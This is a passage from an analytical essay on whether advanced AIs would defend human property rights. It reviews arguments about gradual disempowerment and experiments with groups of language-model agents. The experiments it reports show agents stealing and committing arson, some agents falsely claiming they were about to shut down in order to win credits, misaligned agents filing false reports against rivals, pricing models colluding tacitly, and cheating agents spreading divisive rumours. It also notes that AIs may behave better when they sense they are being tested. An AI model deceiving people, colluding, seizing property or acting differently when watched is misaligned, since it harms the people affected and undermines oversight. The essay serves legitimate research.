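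*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the economic part of this argument. People who lose their wages can still own capital, and if AIs own nothing, all income goes to human owners. Even if AIs earned wages, competition from new copies might push those wages down to the cost of running an AI, or governments could tax the wages at more than 50%. The post predicts that power will end up with a few rich or politically powerful humans. It roughly estimates that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AIs is about a tenth as likely as either that outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AIs.

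This reply is strong if humans own the AIs, but Assadi's proposal gives up the protection of human ownership. The post itself lists wages and property rights for AIs as one way that ownership could pass to them. Assadi's proposal might therefore make a violent seizure less likely while making it easier for humans to lose their share lawfully. In response to a similar objection, *How to Count AIs* argues that if AI corporations do not collect the profits from automation, the few companies that own the technology probably will, and that governments could tax the AI corporations and redistribute the money.

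Kulveit and colleagues worry that redistribution would make people depend on the state just when the state stopped depending on them. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) concludes that governments should pass taxes on AI early, while they still have a reason to look after their citizens. In support, it wrongly claims that most people in oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Both governments spend heavily on their citizens, so these countries are better evidence that people with little political influence can still live comfortably, at least while their rulers choose to share the money.

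Another criticism is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out protest, political movements and conflict, which might slow AI down or stop it. Jedlička accepts that some paths could still end in disempowerment, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. The prospect of resistance makes a smooth decline less likely but is not very reassuring, because resistance works best while employers and armies still need people, and the losses may not be obvious until later. *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* instead questions the assumption that institutions now serve people well enough for their mistakes to get corrected. If that assumption is wrong, remedies based on it may fail too.

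### When the law does the robbing

Katja Grace's *Might law save us from uncaring AI* defines law more strictly, as rules that aim to stop people from dominating one another. If politicians made it legal to steal from Lebanese people, Grace would count that as breaking the law and as an attempt to create a new ruling group. AIs that upheld law in this sense would resist a tax meant to strip humans of their land, even if a legislature had followed the correct procedure in passing it.

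AIs that fear the same treatment would sometimes have good reason to defend this stricter rule. An old AI that deals with a much more capable one is in the same position as the homeowner, so it would benefit from a ban on contracts that exploit the weaker side's ignorance. A tax on idle savings would hurt retired AIs as well as humans. But the land charge falls hardest on owners who need somewhere to sleep and grow food, and no AI expects to become one of them. AIs that keep their savings in shares and computers could see humans lose their farms and not feel that their own property was threatened.

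It can also be hard to tell when a law breaks the stricter rule. Everyone would recognize a violation if a law explicitly singled out humans and confiscated their property. But a land charge has respectable justifications, such as making better use of scarce land, so AIs might not agree that it was robbery. Grace accepts that people can steal from minorities subtly "under the guise of justice", but thinks it is harder to steal from them openly. That difficulty might slow the losses, but AIs could take 2% a year without stealing openly.

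AIs may also care less than people do about having general rules. The abstract of a University of Oxford lecture, *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), traces the value of law to human weaknesses. People are biased, can handle only limited information and struggle to coordinate in large numbers, and rules help them work around these problems. Agents without these weaknesses have less reason to value the rule of law. Such AIs might judge each seizure of property separately and tolerate those that affected only humans.

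Grace's rule could also restrict what humans do to AIs. If a government took more than half of AI wages and gave the money to humans, AIs could reasonably call that robbing one group to benefit another. Humans who want AIs to treat discriminatory taxes as theft may have to give up such taxes themselves. A single-rate tax on all wealth, with equal payments to every human and AI, would be easier to defend, but if AIs vastly outnumbered humans, most of the money would go to AIs.

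## What experiments with groups of AI agents show

Researchers have put groups of language models into simulated towns, markets and fisheries to see how they treat each other. The models act as agents, choosing actions as well as writing text. Depending on the rules, they can steal, punish, report one another or collude. Whatever they own disappears when the simulation ends, so these experiments can test only parts of Assadi's and Filan's arguments.

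### Theft in a simulated town

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) built five copies of a town and let ten agents live in each for 15 days. Four towns each used a different model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four. Each agent started with three credits. It needed credits to recharge its energy, and it died if its energy ran out. It could earn more credits by persuading the others that it had achieved something, or it could steal up to ten at a time from an agent standing nearby. Theft, violence and arson were illegal, and the victim of a theft always learned who the thief was. The agents could file complaints at a police station, pass laws and vote to remove a resident.

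| Model behind the agents | Recorded crimes | Agents alive at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in about four days | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 |
| Mixture of the four | 352 | 3 |

The crime totals are from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a post by Emergence AI, the company that ran the experiment. The paper counts only 237 crimes in the mixed town. The company ran each town several times and published one typical run. The numbers varied between runs, but the pattern stayed the same.

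All five towns had the same laws, so the model mattered much more than the rules. Filan's 0.5% would have been far too low for the mixed town, where half of the agents stole at least once. But the set-up invited crime. Every agent's instructions explained how to steal, but also said that theft was illegal and risky, and one agent's job description included the words "Take what you can". Theft was also a small part of the crime. By the paper's count, the mixed town had 24 thefts and 55 cases of arson, and most of the other crimes were assaults.

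The mixed town gives some evidence that neighbours affect behaviour. Grok agents broke the law in 4.6% of their actions in their own town, but in 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues suggest that calmer neighbours restrained them, though the mixed town had just three Grok agents. Crime there eventually levelled off, but by then seven of the ten residents were dead, so the levelling off is not good evidence that policing worked.

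One Claude agent, Kade, broke the law three times in 4,122 actions, all after a Gemini agent called Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice. Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. This was a kind of policing, but it did not deter Flora, whose arson campaign was still growing two days later.

The Claude town had no crime, but its agents found other ways to get credits. Some told their neighbours that they had run out and would soon shut down, although the town's records showed that they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 of these messages, more than in any other town. On the first day, the agents also passed an "inaction tax", which redistributed credits from residents who were doing too little. Humans who live off their property would be the first to pay a tax like that. The agents probably passed it because of their instructions, though. Under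 the town's constitution, residents had to earn equality by contributing, and the agent that proposed the tax had the job of making inaction expensive.

### Reporting rivals

Instead of fighting a thief, an AI could report the theft to whoever runs the market. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested whether agents would report honestly. They set up three competitions, each lasting 15 rounds, and ran every setting eight times. Half the agents were good and half were bad, and all of them ran versions of the model Qwen3-Next. To make some of the bad agents, the researchers trained the model on insecure code and bad advice, which tends to make a model misbehave in unrelated situations too. Under the simplest rules, a single report removed the accused agent from the competition.

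In two of the competitions, agents marketed products on social media or ran rival chatbot services. The bad agents often reported innocent competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. Good agents disappeared from the competition almost as fast as bad ones.

In the third competition, the agents fished in the same lake, and overfishing could ruin the catch for everyone. The bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. This is probably the best experimental support for Assadi's idea of mutual policing, because agents that broke the rules still reported others that were damaging a resource they all relied on.

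However, the fishing competition made policing easy. Agents gave up nothing by reporting, and each could see how much the others had caught. Overfishing also hurt the agent that reported it, whereas a theft from humans would hurt other AIs only if it made their own savings less safe. The result also depended on how the researchers had made the agents bad. When they told ordinary agents to win at all costs, those agents filed far more false reports in the fishing competition than the agents trained on insecure code and bad advice.

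Ye and Steinhardt then designed better rules, which track how reliable each agent has been and penalize repeated false reports more and more heavily. Their best version removed half as many good agents and the same share of bad ones. A market could use such rules to stop thefts from humans, but only if whoever runs it treats those thefts as violations.

### Paying to punish

Punishing a thief usually requires the punisher to give something up, and language models have mostly been reluctant to do so. In an experiment reported in *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents running the same model played a game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The game multiplied the pot by 1.6 and shared it equally, so the group earned the most if everyone gave everything, but each agent could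 earn more for itself by giving nothing. Before contributing, each agent chose between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not. In the first group, an agent could spend one token to give another member one token or take three away.

The researchers ran the game five times with most models and once with each of the two most expensive. Agents running Llama 3.3 gave 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 people gave in an earlier experiment. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, mostly gave less. OpenAI's o1-mini gave 5.4 on average, and it gave five or fewer 69% of the time.

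The models also kept order differently from people. People punished about five times for every three rewards they gave. No model punished more often than it rewarded, and GPT-4o hardly punished. Rewards were enough to keep some groups cooperating, but protecting property with them would take a lot of resources. If one AI in a thousand steals, a community that relies on rewards has to keep rewarding the 999 honest ones instead of punishing only the thief.

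These models are now old, and later work does not show that reasoning itself makes a model selfish. *CoopEval*, described below, found that newer models without reasoning were just as uncooperative in one-off games. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), groups of agents lived off a shared natural resource for up to 50 rounds, with ten trials for each condition. Groups running DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, survived significantly longer than those running any other model.

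The reluctance to punish has been more consistent. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used a similar game with a common pot and found that the option to punish did not increase cooperation for models of any size. Agents that had just been punished were about as likely as the others to punish in the next round. This is partly a good sign, because agents that do not retaliate are less likely to start a feud. But Kade's thefts from Flora suggest that models may behave differently when they have lasting memories and a home to lose.

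Agents also seem to prefer to leave punishment to someone else. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), groups of agents discussed what rules they should live under. Across 30 runs in three environments, they proposed many penalties, all to be imposed by an overseer or the simulation itself. They never proposed that an agent should give up something of its own to punish another. This fits the earlier argument that each AI would rather leave policing to others, and suggests that AIs might set up a central authority to do it.

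### Boycotts and mediators

Other experiments compared punishment with alternative ways of preventing theft. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) created a market of 18 agents running DeepSeek-V3. Each agent could produce only one of three goods and benefited only from the other two, so it had to trade. When offered a trade, an agent could accept, refuse, or take the goods and give nothing back. Ng and Shen told every agent that it had no obligation to cooperate and that its only goal was to maximize its own total score.

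Ng and Shen ran the market for 200 rounds under eight sets of rules. They started with no agents programmed to steal in every trade and had added 16 by round 151. The table gives the total score of the average honest agent.

| Rule added to the market | Rounds 1–50, before any cheats | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral mediator can carry out trades | 359 | 1,556 |
| Agents can cut ties with cheats | 339 | 1,352 |
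| A regulator fines and suspends offenders | 318 | 1,288 |
| None | 318 | 1,209 |
| Agents can sign contracts with penalties | 271 | 1,130 |
| Everyone can see each agent's reputation | 283 | 1,105 |
| Victims can pay to file a complaint | 206 | 852 |
| Agents can pay to punish others | 189 | 685 |

The market where agents could pay to punish one another did worst. Even before the cheats arrived, it did much worse than the market with no added rule. Ng and Shen think this is because each agent left the punishing to others, but that alone should have made the two markets do about equally well. Perhaps the agents punished one another too often, or traded less because they feared anonymous punishment. Counting the punishments would help to settle this.

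Cutting ties with cheats came second. This supports the earlier point that boycotts are easier to sustain than punishment. But a boycott works only if thieves need partners. The cheats in this market could steal only when another agent agreed to trade with them, whereas an AI that breaks into a pension fund doesn't need the owners' agreement.

The mediator worked best because neither side could cheat once both had handed the trade over to it. The agents used it for 58% of trades. The mediator was much like Assadi's treaty bot. The agents proposed and voted on its designs, but the simulation software carried out the winning one, so no agent could bribe the mediator or build in a back door, which was the main worry about treaty bots.

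To test the mediator against clever opponents, Ng and Shen replaced the programmed cheats with language models and tried six sets of hostile instructions. The most damaging cheats mentioned a real trade and then accused one of the partners of saving its best offers for somebody else. Honest agents could check the trade but not the accusation. In the 50 rounds after the cheats first arrived, honest agents traded with one another 28.5% less than they had when the simpler cheats were present. AIs planning a seizure could use rumours like these to divide the AIs that might stop them.

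Over the whole run, the strongest attack lowered the honest agents' score by 13.3%, but one of the weaker sets of instructions raised it by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that the cheating agents with those instructions accidentally helped by trading more, but both changes could be due to chance because each version was run only once. The gap between the mediator and paying to punish is large enough to be harder to dismiss as chance, although it also comes from single runs.

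*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mediators with other ways of encouraging cooperation. It tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and paired every model with every other. When the models played a game only once, none of them cooperated. Mediators and contracts increased cooperation most. Playing the same partner repeatedly also helped, but this effect fell sharply when partners kept changing, as they would in a large economy.

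Contracts did much worse in Ng and Shen's market. Many agents refused to sign them or let the offers expire, and agents broke 21% of the contracts that came due. Agents completed only 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 12,563 with no added rule. Tewolde and colleagues' games left less room for these problems. Both experiments are better evidence about honesty between AIs that want to trade than about whether AIs would defend a stranger who has nothing to sell.

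### Shared resources and rules without a purpose

Earlier experiments tested whether agents would preserve a resource they all needed. A well-known example is GovSim, a 2024 simulation by Giorgio Piatti and others. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, smaller models in GovSim used up the resource despite good intentions. *PAVE* (2026) describes a similar result in experiments without enforcement, where only the most capable models preserved the resource.

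This offers some hope that more capable AIs would understand why a shared system is worth preserving. But they might also be able to tell which thefts would not destroy it.

Another experiment suggests that agents can learn to enforce a rule that has no direct benefit. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield trained simple agents by trial and error in a game about gathering berries. Some berries were poisonous, but the harm appeared only later, so agents had trouble learning to avoid them. They did better when eating those berries was taboo and other agents punished it. Adding a second taboo, against a harmless berry, helped the agents learn more quickly and reliably to punish violations and obey the rules. The benefit was greatest in the middle of training.

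A rule that protects people who produce nothing might look just as pointless to an AI. Köster and colleagues' result suggests that such a rule could survive as part of a general habit of enforcing rules, and might even strengthen that habit. This would give humans some protection even if AIs did not fear that their own property would be seized next. However, the agents in that experiment learned by trial and error and could not reason about what a rule was for. AIs that can do so might keep only the rules they find useful.

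### Collusion without a plot

Assadi's argument depends partly on plots being hard to organize, because any AI that the plotters approach might report them. Market experiments suggest that AIs can sometimes collude without approaching anyone. *Institutional AI* (2026) builds on an earlier study in which language models ran firms that competed in several markets. The firms divided the markets among themselves even though they could not communicate. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found that models setting prices for profit charged more than they would under competition. Much simpler learning programs have also done this.

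If nobody sends a message, there is none to report, so rewards for informers would not help. But firms can learn to keep prices high because they set them repeatedly and can respond whenever a competitor undercuts them. A one-time seizure gives AIs no chance to practise, so these results are more relevant to slow, legal losses than to a sudden theft. *Institutional AI* also describes research in which online platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping assistants. Consumers lost money even though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement.

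Agents that openly tried to make corrupt deals rarely completed them. In the Grok town, agents made about 25 offers to trade favours or credits for votes and offered five bribes. Akkil and colleagues checked the records of all five towns and found only two completed vote trades, one of which ended in a refund, and no completed bribes. Current models may therefore struggle to hold a coalition together. This is limited comfort, because more capable models would probably be better at it, and models need the same skill to police thieves together.

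### Whose interests the AIs serve

In most of these experiments, the instructions gave the agents a goal of their own, such as maximizing their score. Developers want something different from the models they sell. OpenAI, for example, wants its models to meet the needs of users and developers without causing serious harm to others (*Model Spec*, 2025). An AI like this might guard a pension fund because its owner asked it to, even if it had no savings of its own to protect. This protection could work well, but it would not be evidence for Assadi's mechanism.

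Loyalty between AIs could interfere with both kinds of policing, because an AI that protects other AIs would be a poor choice to guard human property against them. Research from 2026 has examined whether models protect other models.

The experiments are also far smaller and simpler than the world Assadi describes. Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, argue that no real society of AI agents exists yet. They think such a society would need agents with their own objectives, shared rules, freedom to make decisions, and a large population whose members keep dealing with each other. The experiments they reviewed had only some of these features. The simulated town came fairly close, but it had just ten residents and ran on cheaper models because the best ones would have cost too much.

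### An experiment with human owners

None of these experiments included people who owned property and did no work. An experiment that did could test Assadi's argument more directly. Suppose sixty AIs from several developers work in a simulated economy for several months. They keep their memories and savings throughout, and they need savings to pay for the computing time they run on. Ten retired AIs and ten people live off savings of the same size. The instructions describe the law but do not suggest stealing or policing.

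The researchers then have one AI steal from one owner. Any other AI can stop the theft by giving up a small part of its own savings. The victim is a working AI in some runs, a retired AI in others, and a person in the rest. The amount stolen and the cost of stopping the thief do not change between runs.

If the AIs defended working and retired AIs but not people, they would be treating humans and AIs as separate groups. If they defended only those who work, Assadi's argument about obsolescence would be weakened, because AIs that will one day retire would be ignoring a threat to their own future. If they defended nobody, it would probably be because intervening was too burdensome.

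If the AIs did defend people, they might do so only because their developers had trained them to be kind to humans. To check this, the researchers could repeat the experiment with AIs that have no savings and receive their computing time for free. If Assadi's argument is right, these AIs would intervene less often, and AIs that expected newer models to replace them would intervene more often. The researchers could test the second prediction by telling some groups that replacements were coming and others that progress had stopped.

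It would be just as important to watch how the AIs react to a successful theft from a person. If they began hiding their savings, investing less or refusing to deal with the thief, they would be treating the theft as a warning about their own property. If they carried on as before, robbing humans would not have damaged the property system, and AIs' fear of being robbed next would give humans little protection. In some runs, the researchers could also pool human and AI savings in one fund to see whether mixed ownership makes AIs more willing to defend it.

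The experiment would need many runs. Copies of one model tend to act alike, so sixty AIs in one economy do not provide sixty independent results. If AIs defended retired AIs in three runs out of five and people in two out of five, the difference could easily be due to chance. If the figures were 60 out of 100 and 40 out of 100, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than one time in a hundred.

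Some problems would remain even with thousands of runs. The AIs might realize they were in a test and behave better than usual. The people in the experiment would also be less helpless than the humans in Assadi's future, because the researchers could still switch off the computers, and the AIs might know it.
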